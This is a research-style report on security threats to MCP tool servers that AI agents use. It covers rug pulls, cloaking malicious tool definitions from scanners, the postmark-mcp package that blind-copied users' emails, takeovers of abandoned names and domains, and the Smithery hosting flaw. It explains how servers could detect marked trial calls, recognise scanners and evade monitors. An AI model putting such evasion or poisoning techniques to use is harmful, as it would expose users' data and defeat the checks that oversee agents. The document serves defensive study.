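Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested result monitoring on servers that behaved honestly for a set number of calls and then turned hostile. Their monitor learned what normal responses looked like during the honest period and compared later responses with them. With the monitor, the attacks still succeeded 42.7% of the time on average, down from 69.5% without it. All of the attacks worked through the server's responses, so the researchers didn't test whether monitoring would detect a server that copies queries but answers them correctly.

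Zhou and colleagues report better figures for MCPShield, which combines trial calls, isolation and a review of past behaviour. None of the six models tested withstood a rug pull without it, but their average defence rates with it ranged from 79% to 98%. However, MCPShield confines the server's actions and records them as they happen, which the user can do only if the server runs on their side. Its trial calls also carry a marker that identifies them as trials, so a hostile server could detect them and act harmlessly only during those calls.

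A client can make its test calls harder for the server to recognise. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the client makes up to 512 test calls when the user approves a tool. It stores the responses, leaving out details that normally vary, such as timestamps. Later it repeats a secret random selection of the calls and compares the new responses with the stored ones.

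The chance of catching a change depends on how many inputs it affects. Suppose an unchanged tool always gives the same answer to the same input, and the altered version answers differently on a share *p* of inputs. The chance that at least one of *n* random test calls exposes the difference is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the change affects 5% of inputs, 64 test calls have a 96% chance of finding it. If it affects 1%, the chance falls to 47%. If the server only starts keeping copies of queries, its outputs stay the same, so no number of test calls will reveal the change.

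Chen and colleagues found that their results with a live near-copy of a tool followed this formula. They also tested ten altered tools. For eight of them, the client wrongly accepted the altered version in 15.4% of trials with 8 test calls, 0.6% with 32, and none with 64. The client accepted the other two every time, because none of the stored test calls triggered the altered behaviour. When an agent carried out 16 tasks using altered servers, the full set of checks reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 to 9. The two tools that the client always accepted caused all the remaining corruption.

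Repeated test calls can also flag honest servers. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues repeated their test calls on 59 tools from 16 published servers, keeping each server at a fixed version. Seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with new content, and three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation brought in another version of a library. The seventh, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, was giving entirely different responses by day 55. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

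The law firm could avoid some false alarms by running its test queries on a folder whose contents never change. It would still need someone to investigate the remaining alarms, and a full check of 512 calls can take minutes on a slow server. The method also suits a search tool much better than one that sends emails or places orders, because every test call runs the tool.

### Proof of the running code

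Hardware attestation offers more direct evidence. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, which the operator's own system software can't read or alter. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how a client can check an enclave before trusting it with data:

1. The hardware platform computes a digest of the exact program loaded into the enclave. This digest is called a measurement.
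2. The platform signs the measurement with a key that the client can trace to the hardware vendor. The signed statement also covers the enclave's encryption key, so it applies to the connection in use.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
4. The client sends its data only if both checks succeed.

If the search provider ran its program in an enclave, adding the line that saves queries would change the program's measurement, and the client could refuse to send anything. The measurement reveals changes to running code, just as a digest reveals changes to a definition.

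Attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues write. Somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless, and confirm that it produces the program with the attested measurement. The second check requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical program.

Reproducible builds are rare even among developers who use enclaves. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 enclave projects and products, not tool servers in particular. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference to compare it with, or both. The researchers could reproduce only ten, three of those with unpublished information from the developers. Without a reproducible build, a measurement can still show that the code has changed since approval, but not whether the approved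 code was already copying queries.

Xie and colleagues built a working example, a relay that passes messages between agents and the companies that run language models. Its trusted part has only 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. A document search is harder to protect because it needs an index, storage and perhaps other companies' services. An attested program could still send each query to an ordinary database outside the enclave. The relay avoids this by fixing its permitted destinations in the measured program. The relay's security claims exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. Every legitimate update would also produce a new measurement for somebody to review.

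*Attested Tool-Server Admission*, the proposed MCP extension, uses "attestation" in a weaker sense. The server publishes a document that lets a client verify who the server is, but not which code it runs. The law firm could use it to confirm that it had reached the right search provider, but in this example the provider itself is keeping the queries.

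## Can a server show reviewers one thing and users another?

A hosted server generates a new response to each `tools/list` request, so it can send a harmless definition to a security scanner and a malicious one to a chosen user at the same time. Security researchers call this cloaking, and it was common on the web long before agents. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how malicious websites recognise security bots and show them a harmless page, while showing the intended victims the malicious one. The sites stay online longer because the bots find nothing wrong.

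In an ordinary rug pull, the definition changes for everyone, so a later scan could find the new text. With cloaking, the server may never change the copy it shows the scanner. It can also send its target a malicious definition on the first connection, leaving the target's client with no harmless copy for comparison.

### How a server can tell who is asking

The table lists the main signals and what the July 2026 revision of MCP permits a server to do with each.

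| Signal | Whom it could separate | Rule for the tool list |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One customer from all the others | MAY vary by the user's authorisation |
| Network address | A scanner in a data centre from an employee in an office | Not mentioned, but the list MUST NOT vary by connection |
| Client's declared name | A known scanner from an ordinary client | Servers SHOULD NOT change their behaviour because of it |
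| Time | Reviewers this week from users next month | MAY change over time |
| Earlier tool calls | A reviewer who tries a tool once from a regular user | MUST NOT change because of them |

An attacker will ignore these rules, but they help everyone else decide whether a difference between two lists is suspicious.

The account is the most precise signal a server can use to tell reviewers from users. OpenAI asks plugin developers to supply a test account for its review team, so a developer knows which account the reviewers are likely to use.

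Before July, a client sent its name once, in the opening handshake. Now clients SHOULD send their name and version with every request, including each `tools/list`. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal that removed the handshake, would have made the name compulsory. The final rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), allow a user or developer to configure a client to leave it out.

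The change probably doesn't help attackers much, because servers could already read the client's name when a session began. It may even help reviewers. MCP doesn't verify the name, so a scanner can send the name of a popular client instead of its own.

### Why honest servers give users different lists

The July revision bans servers from varying their tool list by connection but expressly lets them vary it by user. The Model Context Protocol tools page gives the example of a server that returns only the tools the user has permission to use. In SEP-2567, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander explains that this is still allowed because a client sends its credentials with each request, so the server can choose the right list without storing anything about the connection.

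Suppose the imaginary library server offers `library_hours` to everyone, adds `my_loans` for readers who have logged in, and adds `cancel_fine` for librarians. Even if the server is honest, a stranger, a reader and a librarian would each get a different digest of their whole tool list. If the server sent one reader a poisoned description of `my_loans`, that reader's digest would also differ, but nobody could tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was an attack or ordinary permissions.

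Comparing the tools one by one works better. Honest filtering adds or removes whole tools, so `library_hours` should have the same definition for everybody, and `my_loans` the same definition for every reader. Some differences are still hard to interpret, because the specification doesn't state whether two users may receive different definitions of the same tool. An honest server might tailor one, for example by listing only the branches where a reader is registered. An attacker can also put the malicious text in a tool that only the target receives, so nobody else has a copy to compare.

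The `cacheScope` label allows a small check. A "public" list should be identical for all users, so if two users receive different public lists at the same time, something is wrong. A "private" label is much less informative, because the Model Context Protocol project's Python development kit marks every list as private by default, even if all users get the same one.

Some connections still follow the older rules, which let lists vary between sessions. Clients and servers built with the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript development kit keep using the 2025 protocol unless their developers opt in to the new one, according to the kit's guide *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

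### Evidence from tool servers

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured cloaking by tool servers. The closest real case is Deadbugz, whose delayed change reached regular users but not reviewers who tried each tool only once. Pillar Security could trigger the change itself, so Deadbugz did not choose its targets by account. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration did not single out particular users either.

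Research scanners often behave differently from real users, which would make them easier for a server to recognise. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a scanner that starts a server, fetches its tool list, calls some of the tools and records every message. When it chooses tools to explore, it avoids those that seem to delete or change things, and it supplies only minimal inputs. These precautions are sensible, but people using the tools for work would behave differently. The paper also warns that a shallow scan can miss tools that need particular files or settings.

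Surveys of hosted servers may reveal even less. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found candidates through search engines for internet-connected machines, then sent each one a handshake request to confirm it was a working server. If a server offers some tools only to particular accounts, a survey conducted without access to those accounts will miss them.

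Attackers may not need cloaking if scanners are easy to fool in other ways. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a definition scanner with rules from Cisco on 731 sessions with malicious servers. The scanner caught 116 (16%). One of its rules looked for exact phrases from published attacks and missed the same instructions when they were reworded. Also, 52 of the 82 malicious servers had altered behaviour but unchanged definitions, so the scanner had no malicious text to find. The study did not test cloaking.

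### A comparison with the web

Researchers have measured such differences on websites. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular sites with a program that identified itself first as Chrome and then as various AI agents. When the program used the name ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for users, 74% of sites returned the same page they had sent to Chrome, 21% refused the request and 5% returned a different page.

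Many of the different pages had little to do with AI. An unfamiliar research bot also received a different page on 2.9% of sites, often because a site sends a simpler version to anything that isn't a browser. Only four sites sent AI agents text that was written for AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three were documentation sites, and the fourth was a major news publisher that included a bank's sponsored copy only in the page it sent to AI agents.

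The researchers also used Anthropic's page-fetching service to request 180 pages that had blocked their own program when it gave the service's name, and the service retrieved 77% of them. It sent the same name but from Anthropic's published network addresses, so many sites were probably checking the address too. A server could also use the address to recognise a tool scanner that borrows a popular client's name.

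These figures can't show how many tool servers use cloaking. Criminals' sites are also unlikely to appear on a list of the most popular websites.

### Recording and comparing what clients receive

Clients can respond to cloaking by storing every definition they receive, along with the time and the account in use. An investigator could then recover the malicious text even after the server had gone back to the harmless version. If the user's copy was malicious from the start, though, the investigator can find the difference only by comparing it with someone else's copy.

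The record has to include the tool's definition. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes a log of the client's decisions in which each entry is tied to the one before, so that later tampering is detectable. The entries contain details such as a tool's name or the reason for a refusal, but not the tool's description. An investigator could therefore prove that the client had accepted a server, but could not learn from the log what the model had read. The proposal also has the client refuse tools that are not on an approved list. This would stop the model from using an extra tool sent only to the targeted user, but would not catch a new description of an approved tool.

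Clients in different places can also compare digests of the definitions they receive. If a server recognises scanners by their name or address and sends them a different definition, their digests will differ from those of ordinary users. The comparison should include the server's general instructions, since these can also reach the model and the server could tailor them in the same way.

Comparing digests between users is much less effective against an attacker with few targets. If a server picks one user in a thousand at random, a group of 100 volunteers has less than a 10% chance of including a target. An attacker targeting one law firm won't choose at random, so the volunteers may all see the harmless version. The firm would learn more by comparing digests between colleagues with the same access rights, because an honest server has little reason to treat them differently. This also fails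 if the attacker targets everyone at the firm.

The people comparing digests also need to know how much variation is normal. Chen and colleagues fetched each web page several times as the same browser to see how much it changed on its own. This step reduced the share of sites their method would flag by chance from 7.2% to 0.9%. Tool lists should vary far less than web pages, since they contain no headlines or rotating adverts. But an operator who updates the copies of a busy server one after another will briefly send different tool lists to different users, so a client should repeat the comparison before raising an alarm.

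### Checking the copy that the model will read

A scanner inside the user's client doesn't need a second copy of the definition. It examines the definition that the model is about to receive, so a harmless version sent to reviewers elsewhere doesn't affect the result. This also works with per-user lists. However, the scanner has to check the same response that the client will use, because the server could answer a separate `tools/list` request differently.

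A scanner inside a client still has to recognise malicious text, and the one that caught 16% of malicious sessions would presumably do no better there. In the same study, a language model that examined the operating system's record of each session caught 717 of the 731 malicious sessions, including 602 that the definition scanner had missed. Such a record covers only the machine it comes from, so this method suits local servers better than hosted ones.

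Platforms that review tools centrally can make their tests look more like normal use. For example, a platform could test a tool server from ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't know about, with realistic files and several days of use. *SkillSentry* (2026) does something similar for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It builds a small environment designed to trigger the suspected behaviour, then runs a task with and without the skill.

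A platform can also give users the copy of a tool's definition that it reviewed, as ChatGPT does for public plugins. A malicious definition sent only to one user would then not reach that user's model. But a single reviewed copy can't reflect each user's permissions, and the server can still return different results to different users.

### A public log of definitions

Web browsers rely on certificates, which vouch for a website's identity, and an attacker with a false certificate might show it only to the victim. Certificate Transparency was designed to expose such certificates. As *VCT* (2026) explains, it requires certificates to go into public logs that anyone can check and that allow only additions. A similar log for tool definitions would work as follows:

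1. The log computes a digest of each entry, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, called the root, represents the whole log.
2. The log's operator signs the root and the number of entries.
3. To prove that a definition is in the log, the operator supplies the few other digests needed to recompute the root. A log of a million entries needs only about 20.
4. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the old entries, unchanged.

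If clients refused every definition that wasn't in the log, an attacker could still send a poisoned definition to a single user, but would have to publish it in the log first.

A dishonest log operator could try to show the victim one version of the log and everyone else another. According to *PCM* (2026), some logs use witnesses to prevent this. Witnesses are independent parties that countersign a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen. Users can also compare roots with each other, even if their tool lists differ, because everyone should see the same log.

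*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an append-only log for MCP, mainly as a record for later audits. The system adds each definition to the log after accepting it, and protection against tampering depends on someone keeping copies of the roots elsewhere. The log could expose cloaking only if many users shared it and their clients checked it before accepting a definition.

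Per-user tool lists make a shared log harder to run. If the log stored complete lists, it might need an entry for every combination of permissions. Storing each tool separately would let users share most entries, but tailored definitions would still add many more, and a malicious one could go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate variants. Some companies would also not want to publish the names of their internal tools.

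Somebody also has to read the entries. Web domain owners have a clear interest in looking for certificates they did not request, but the owner of a cloaking tool server is the attacker. Security companies, client vendors or users would therefore have to check the entries, and they would need a reliable way to recognise a malicious definition.

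## How do locally installed servers change without a new approval?

A local server gets new code only when a program on the user's machine downloads it, whereas the operator of a hosted server can replace its code remotely. Often the download is done by the launch command, which the client runs every time it starts the server. If the command doesn't name a version, the user may be running a different release from the one they approved.

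### Which release a launch command starts

Suppose the developer of the imaginary library server publishes it as a package called `library-server`. A user first runs it on Monday, when the newest release is 1.4.2. The developer publishes 1.5.0 on Wednesday, and the user restarts the client on Thursday. The table covers three common ways to start a local server: `npx` for JavaScript packages, `uvx` for Python packages, and Docker, which runs a program from an image (a bundle that includes all the software the program needs).

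| Program | Command without a fixed version | Release it runs on Thursday | Command fixed to Monday's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npx` | `npx -y library-server` | 1.5.0 | `npx -y library-server@1.4.2` |
| `uvx` | `uvx library-server` | 1.4.2 | `uvx library-server@1.4.2` |
| Docker | `docker run -i library-server` | 1.4.2 | `docker run -i library-server@sha256:…` |

A colleague who ran any of the unfixed commands for the first time on Thursday would get 1.5.0.

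The `-y` in the `npx` command makes `npx` download the package without asking for confirmation. The user wouldn't be asked even without `-y`, because an MCP client connects the server's input to itself and, according to npm's documentation, `npx` assumes "yes" when its input doesn't come from a terminal.

Chi's *Pin your MCP server versions* describes a command that doesn't fix a version as an instruction to run whatever release the package index offers at startup. This is roughly right for `npx`. If the command gives only a package name, `npx` looks up the current release and reuses its earlier download only if the two match, as npm (2026) explains in a code change.

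`npx` does not always run the newest release. If the project folder already contains a copy of the package, `npx` runs that copy, whatever its version. It does the same with a copy installed for the whole machine, according to the source code reproduced in Socket's *libnpmexec*. Microsoft (2026) warns that a machine with an old version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript packages, may get a release that is years out of date, because npm now prefers releases compatible with the installed Node over the newest one.

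According to Astral, the company that makes `uvx`, the tool downloads the newest release on first use and then keeps running that copy. It downloads another only if the user requests a different version, or clears or refreshes the cache where `uvx` stores its downloads. Docker also uses the image already on the machine by default, and downloads one only if it is missing.

Adding `@latest` to the package name makes both `npx` and `uvx` fetch the newest release. Docker's `latest` is only the default image tag, and it doesn't trigger a check for a newer image.

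A `uvx` server with no fixed version can therefore stay the same for months and then jump several releases when someone clears the cache. People clear caches for ordinary reasons such as troubleshooting. In *Problems setting up the local MCP Server through Claude code*, Adam_Heaney1 asked why a Shopify tool server wouldn't start. The reply recommended deleting the `npx` cache, which had fixed the fault every time its author had seen it.

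A user can also request a range of versions, such as any release that begins with 1. jeff-an (2024), in *[BUG] npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match*, found that on some machines `npx` kept running an old copy when given a range. The notes for version 11.2.0 in npm's *Releases* (2025) list a fix, so the behaviour may depend on how old the user's npm is. That version also added commands for inspecting the `npx` cache, including `npm cache npx ls`, which lists its contents.

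The number of people who use commands without a fixed version is unknown. Chi writes that most getting-started guides omit the version but gives no count, and nobody seems to have published one. Examples are easy to find, though. Microsoft's sample configuration for VS Code omits the version, and the reply about Shopify's server recommended `@latest`.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, an update to a working tool server called `postmark-mcp` began copying its users' emails to an outsider. Postmark, a service companies use to send messages such as receipts and password resets, had written a tool server and put the code on GitHub. Postmark states that it had never published the server on npm's package index. Somebody else published it there as `postmark-mcp`.

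The security company Koi discovered the theft. It reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code, which added an outside address as a blind-copy recipient to every email the agent sent. The server added this recipient itself, after the model had requested the email. Koi found no other change, so a client that compared tool definitions would not have detected the change.

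Looking up the publisher wouldn't have helped much either. Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects. He didn't answer Koi's questions, and he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads but didn't remove copies already installed on users' machines.

Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16, released on 17 September (The Hacker News, 2025), because it behaved differently from earlier releases. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV, a public database of software flaws, added an entry the next day (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists a version 1.0.18 that also contained malware, so the publisher had continued releasing updates.

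Nobody knows how many emails he received. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 were copied each day, guessing that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

Other figures suggest far fewer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life and dates its first upload to 15 September. If that date is right, all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, which doesn't fit Koi's account of a tool that earned its users' trust over months. Some of the downloads were of harmless versions, and others probably came from automated systems that copy or scan every new package.

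A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft, while one with a plain `npx -y postmark-mcp` command would normally have received the malicious release the next time the client started the server. But someone who installed the package on 18 September and pinned the current version would have pinned the malicious one. A version number also doesn't show who published a package, and users of `postmark-mcp` had reason to think it came from Postmark.

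### Why a fixed version can still bring new code

Adding a version number, which Chi calls "the entire fix", locks the version of only the server's own package. Developers often list the server's dependencies as version ranges. The range `^4.2.0`, for example, accepts 4.2.0 and any later version that begins with 4. When npm installs the server on a new machine, it chooses a version of each dependency from the permitted range. Two colleagues who install the server a month apart with the same `library-server@1.4.2` command can therefore run different code.

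A new release of a dependency usually changes nothing by itself on a machine that already has the server. `npx` checks whether the stored release of the server is still the right one and, if so, reuses it along with its stored dependencies. The new dependency arrives with the next fresh download, such as on a new laptop or after someone clears the cache. Agents that run on temporary cloud machines are more exposed because each machine may start empty and download everything again.

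A team can keep dependencies from changing by using a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. The lockfile usually also records a digest of each package file. An installer that checks only the version number relies on the package index to supply the same file each time. With the digest, the installer can detect any change to the file and refuse to install it.

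A lockfile helps only if the launch command uses it. A team could install the library server in a small project, keep the lockfile in its shared code, and have the client start the server from the project's folder. `npx` uses a project's own copy of a package if there is one, so even a command without a version would then run the locked release.

A container digest covers more because it identifies a whole Docker image, including the server, its dependencies and the system software around them. Chi recommends digests over tags because a publisher can move a tag to a different image. But a digest doesn't cover anything the container downloads after it starts. If the image runs `npx -y library-server` at startup instead of containing the server itself, the server can change while the digest stays the same.

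Python users have a simpler option. In *Using uvx in GitHub Actions in a cache-friendly way*, Willison sets a cut-off date, and `uvx` chooses the newest release available on that date. The date also applies to dependencies, so it can hold back a package and everything it depends on. Moving the date forward updates them all at once, which is convenient but gives a reviewer more to read.

npm has also limited what a package can do while it is being installed. Packages can include install scripts, which used to run automatically as soon as npm downloaded them, before anyone started the server. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' scripts unless a project explicitly allows them. The new version came out in July. By default it also refuses dependencies that come from Git, a system for storing source code, or from an arbitrary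 web address, according to The Hacker News (2026). These changes make a malicious dependency less dangerous at installation, but they wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`. Its extra line was part of the server's ordinary code and ran when the agent sent an email.

### Extensions and plugins that update themselves

Many users install local servers without ever seeing a launch command. A desktop extension packs a local server and its dependencies into one file, which Claude's desktop app can install with a click. When Anthropic introduced the format in June 2025, it listed automatic updates among the features.

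Bundling a server with its dependencies prevents the dependencies from changing separately. But one automatic update can replace the whole bundle, and the user has no command of their own where they could pin the version. Their protection then depends on whoever checks the update before the app installs it.

Anthropic's directory scans every new version of a Claude plugin, but a plugin can contain a launch command for a tool server instead of the server's code. If the command is `npx -y library-server`, the plugin can pass the scan and stay the same while new releases change the server it starts. A directory could prevent much of this by rejecting launch commands that lack a fixed version.

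### Consent to a command and the registry's version rules

MCP's rule on one-click installation comes from SEP-1024, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025). Delimarsky proposed it because some clients could run commands hidden in installation links without showing them to the user. The client MUST show the full command, warn that it may be dangerous, get the user's approval, and let the user cancel.

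For the library server, the dialog would show `npx -y library-server`. That text would still be accurate after the release of 1.5.0, because the user approved a command to fetch the package, not a particular release of it. Delimarsky's proposal applies only to new installations and lets existing servers continue as before. It acknowledges that users may still approve harmful commands, that attackers may disguise them, and that clients may implement the rule badly. It doesn't discuss later updates.

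Including the version in the command makes the user's consent more meaningful and can trigger a new approval prompt when the version changes. For example, Cursor asks for approval again after any edit to a server's configuration, including a change from `@1.4.2` to `@1.5.0`.

Under the Model Context Protocol project's version rules, each entry published in the official MCP registry must have its own version string, and the publisher can't change any part of the entry afterwards. The registry, which is still in preview, rejects version strings that look like ranges. According to the project's FAQ, publishers currently can't delete a server from the registry either.

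An entry for a local server can contain two version numbers, one for the entry itself and one for the package it points to. The sample entry in the Model Context Protocol documentation uses 1.0.0 for both. The project recommends keeping them the same to avoid confusion, but doesn't require it. A client that builds its launch command from the entry could copy the exact package version. The user would then get a fixed version without needing to know what that means.

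That protection disappears if the client automatically moves to whichever entry the registry marks as "latest". The registry normally marks the entry with the highest version number, but if it can't read a new entry's version string as a standard version number, it marks that entry as the latest. Nobody can rewrite an old entry, but the entry only points to a package. It doesn't fix the package's dependencies, which can differ from one installation to the next.

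### Missed fixes and delayed updates

Fixing a server's version has a serious drawback, despite Chi's claim that it has "zero downside", because it also stops security patches from arriving. Someone who fixed the database server DBHub at version 0.22.2 would keep the flaw in its read-only mode until they edited the command, while someone running `npx` without a fixed version would normally get the patch at the next start. Running `uvx` without a fixed version is perhaps the worst choice, since the user can miss a patch for months and still receive an unreviewed release when the cache is cleared.

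Chi recommends updating deliberately by following the project's releases, reading the list of changes, editing the version number and recording why. A company that already manages its software this way can treat a tool server like any other dependency, but an individual is more likely to pin the version once and forget about it.

The list of changes is also weak evidence, because the attacker may have written it. Comparing the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` would have exposed the extra line, but only if the reviewer used the packages published on npm. The GitHub project of the same name belonged to the real Postmark and contained nothing malicious.

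A waiting period takes less work than a review. The user's package manager (the program that installs packages) ignores new releases until they reach a certain age, by which time somebody may have caught the malicious ones. The blogger Robert reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has blocked releases less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026. npm added a similar setting in February, but it is off by default.

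Even if everybody waits to install a new release, security companies can notice an attack by scanning the package as soon as it appears. Koi's software found the change in `postmark-mcp` this way. But eight days passed between the harmful release and Koi's public report, so neither a 24-hour delay nor a one-week delay would have protected users who updated as soon as it ended.

Longer waiting periods hold back more security fixes. npm 12 added a warning for when the waiting period blocks a fix for a known flaw. Users can exempt packages they trust, but `npx` has not always applied these exemptions. In *fix(libnpmexec): honor min-release-age-exclude in npx*, Sanjays2402 showed in July 2026 that with a three-day waiting period, `npx` refused a new release of an exempted package even when the command named the exact version. To install an urgent fix, a user would have had to switch off the waiting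 period.

Whether to fix a server's version or let it update automatically depends on what the server can reach. If it can send emails or alter records, a fixed version with reviewed updates seems worth the effort, provided somebody watches for security fixes and can install them without delay. If it is confined to a sandbox with no private data, automatic updates may be safer overall, because a malicious release could do little there and security fixes would arrive even if the user forgot about them.

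## What happens when a trusted server changes hands or is abandoned?

Somebody else can take over a server's name, launch command or web address without changing it, and inherit the approvals that users gave the previous owner. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over a trusted project can reach its existing users with what looks like a routine update, whereas one who imitates a well-known name has to persuade people to install something new.

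| Route | What looks the same to the user | Where a trace might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the whole account or business | Everything, including the publisher's name | A company announcement or new terms of service |
| New maintainer | Server name, launch command, past reviews | The package's list of maintainers |
| Stolen publishing account | Everything, including the publisher's name | Login records that only the real owner can see |
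| Lapsed domain | Web address, with a valid security certificate | The domain's new registration date |
| Deleted or renamed account that a stranger registers | The link, the account name and the project name | The account's creation date |
| Break-in at a hosting company | Web address, publisher and published source code | The hosting company's own records |

None of these traces appears in a `tools/list` response, so a user would have to go looking for them.

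As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a tool server turning malicious after a sale or handover. (`postmark-mcp` turned malicious under its original publisher.) But researchers have found servers that strangers could have taken over.

### A new maintainer or a stolen account

The best-known handover to go wrong happened in 2018 and involved `event-stream`, a JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. When a stranger offered to maintain it, Tarr gave him the right to publish new versions. The newcomer made some ordinary changes, then added a dependency called `flatmap-stream`. A later release of that dependency contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of one wallet app, and nobody noticed for more than a month.

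A tool server could change hands without its users noticing. The developer of the imaginary `library-server` package might hand it to a helpful volunteer, and every user whose launch command fetches the newest release would then run the volunteer's code. The package's page would list a new maintainer, but the client doesn't show that page.

An attacker with a leaked credential can change a trusted server without the developer's cooperation. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined 5,659 sample configurations that developers had posted on mcp.so, a public catalogue of tool servers. Nine contained a GitHub token, a secret that lets a program act as the account's owner. The developers had apparently misunderstood a template and pasted in their own tokens. Five still worked in July 2025. An attacker could have used one of them to add malicious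 tool definitions to the developer's public code under the developer's name. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

### Names that become available again

Many catalogues of tool servers store no code and only link to projects on GitHub. If a developer deletes their GitHub account, the account name becomes available to anyone after 90 days. A stranger can then register it and create a project with the old name, so that the old link leads to the stranger's project.

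Renaming a GitHub account creates a similar opening. GitHub redirects the old link to the new one, so nothing seems broken. But if somebody else registers the old name and recreates the project there, the redirect stops and the old link leads to their code.

Li and Gao looked for both problems in June and July 2025. They collected 67,057 servers from six sources, including 52,539 from four catalogues that link elsewhere. They checked whether the GitHub account in each link still existed. They found 212 listings with deleted accounts and 304 with renamed accounts whose old names appeared to be free, together about 1% of the listings. For 139 of the 304, a server of the same name was also listed under the developer's new account, so users could easily pick the wrong one.

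The true number of servers open to takeover is probably lower, partly because some servers appear in more than one catalogue. GitHub also permanently retires the names of projects that have had enough downloads. Li and Gao searched for missing accounts but did not try to register the names, so they would not have detected which names were retired.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested this more directly for agent skills. They created GitHub accounts under the abandoned names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old project names, without creating any projects. Seven projects were open to takeover, and 121 skills in two marketplaces pointed to them. They kept the account names so that nobody else could use them. Most of the affected skills were obscure, with a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The total could be higher, because the researchers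 tested only projects with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

A takeover on GitHub affects only people who get the code from there. Someone who runs `npx library-server` gets it from npm, where the package has a separate owner. But package names can also become available to others, as when someone deletes a project from the Python Package Index. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a case in which AI-written skills contained `npx` commands for packages that didn't exist, and attackers then registered the names.

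A hosted server's weak point is its domain. If the library server's developer forgets to renew the domain, whoever buys it can obtain a valid certificate and run a server at the same address. The client would connect as usual, and if the user's configuration includes a fixed API key, the client may send that key to the new owner with its first request, before the model has called any tool.

The Hacker News' *Domain Security* (August 2026) reported that criminals had spent nearly $7 million on expired domains, mainly to redirect the old sites' visitors to scams and malware. The report doesn't mention tool servers, but an agent that regularly reconnects to a server could be redirected in the same way if the server's domain expired and someone else bought it.

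### The Smithery flaw

A company that hosts many servers can expose all of them at once. Smithery runs a catalogue of tool servers and hosts them, building each one from code its developer keeps on GitHub. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes a way to break into this system, which the security company's researchers found in June 2025.

Smithery let developers choose which folder to build from but didn't check that the folder belonged to their own project. Researchers submitted a test server and obtained files from the machine that built it. One file held a password-like token for the cloud company where Smithery ran its servers. Smithery needed the token only to store finished servers, but anyone holding it could also run commands on them. The token covered 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers.

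The researchers ran a harmless command on a hosted server. They also recorded the requests clients were sending to one of the hosted servers, and these included a client's API key. An attacker could have collected such keys from thousands of users or rewritten the servers' code and tool definitions. Each server would have kept its name, address and listed developer, and the developer's code on GitHub would still have looked clean.

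GitGuardian only demonstrated the attack and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It reported the problem on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian compares the flaw with a real attack earlier that year on the sales software company Salesloft, in which the attackers abused stored access to its customers' systems.

Few Smithery users could have avoided the risk by choosing a different server in the same catalogue. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 150 servers listed there and reached 56, all of them on Smithery's own domain. Users could have limited the damage by giving each server a short-lived credential with narrow permissions, but GitGuardian found that most hosted servers relied on long-lived keys.

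### How many servers are unmaintained?

What happens depends on whether "unmaintained" means the server no longer responds, its code has disappeared, or nobody has changed the code for a while.

For hosted servers in the official registry, the best recent figures are from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They drew a random sample of 1,000 servers and tried to contact each one on 24 October and again on 24 November 2026. The number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119. A fault at a single host accounted for 47 of the 119, and without those servers the number rose from 40 to 72. Of the 40 servers they couldn't reach in October, 34 were unreachable again in November.

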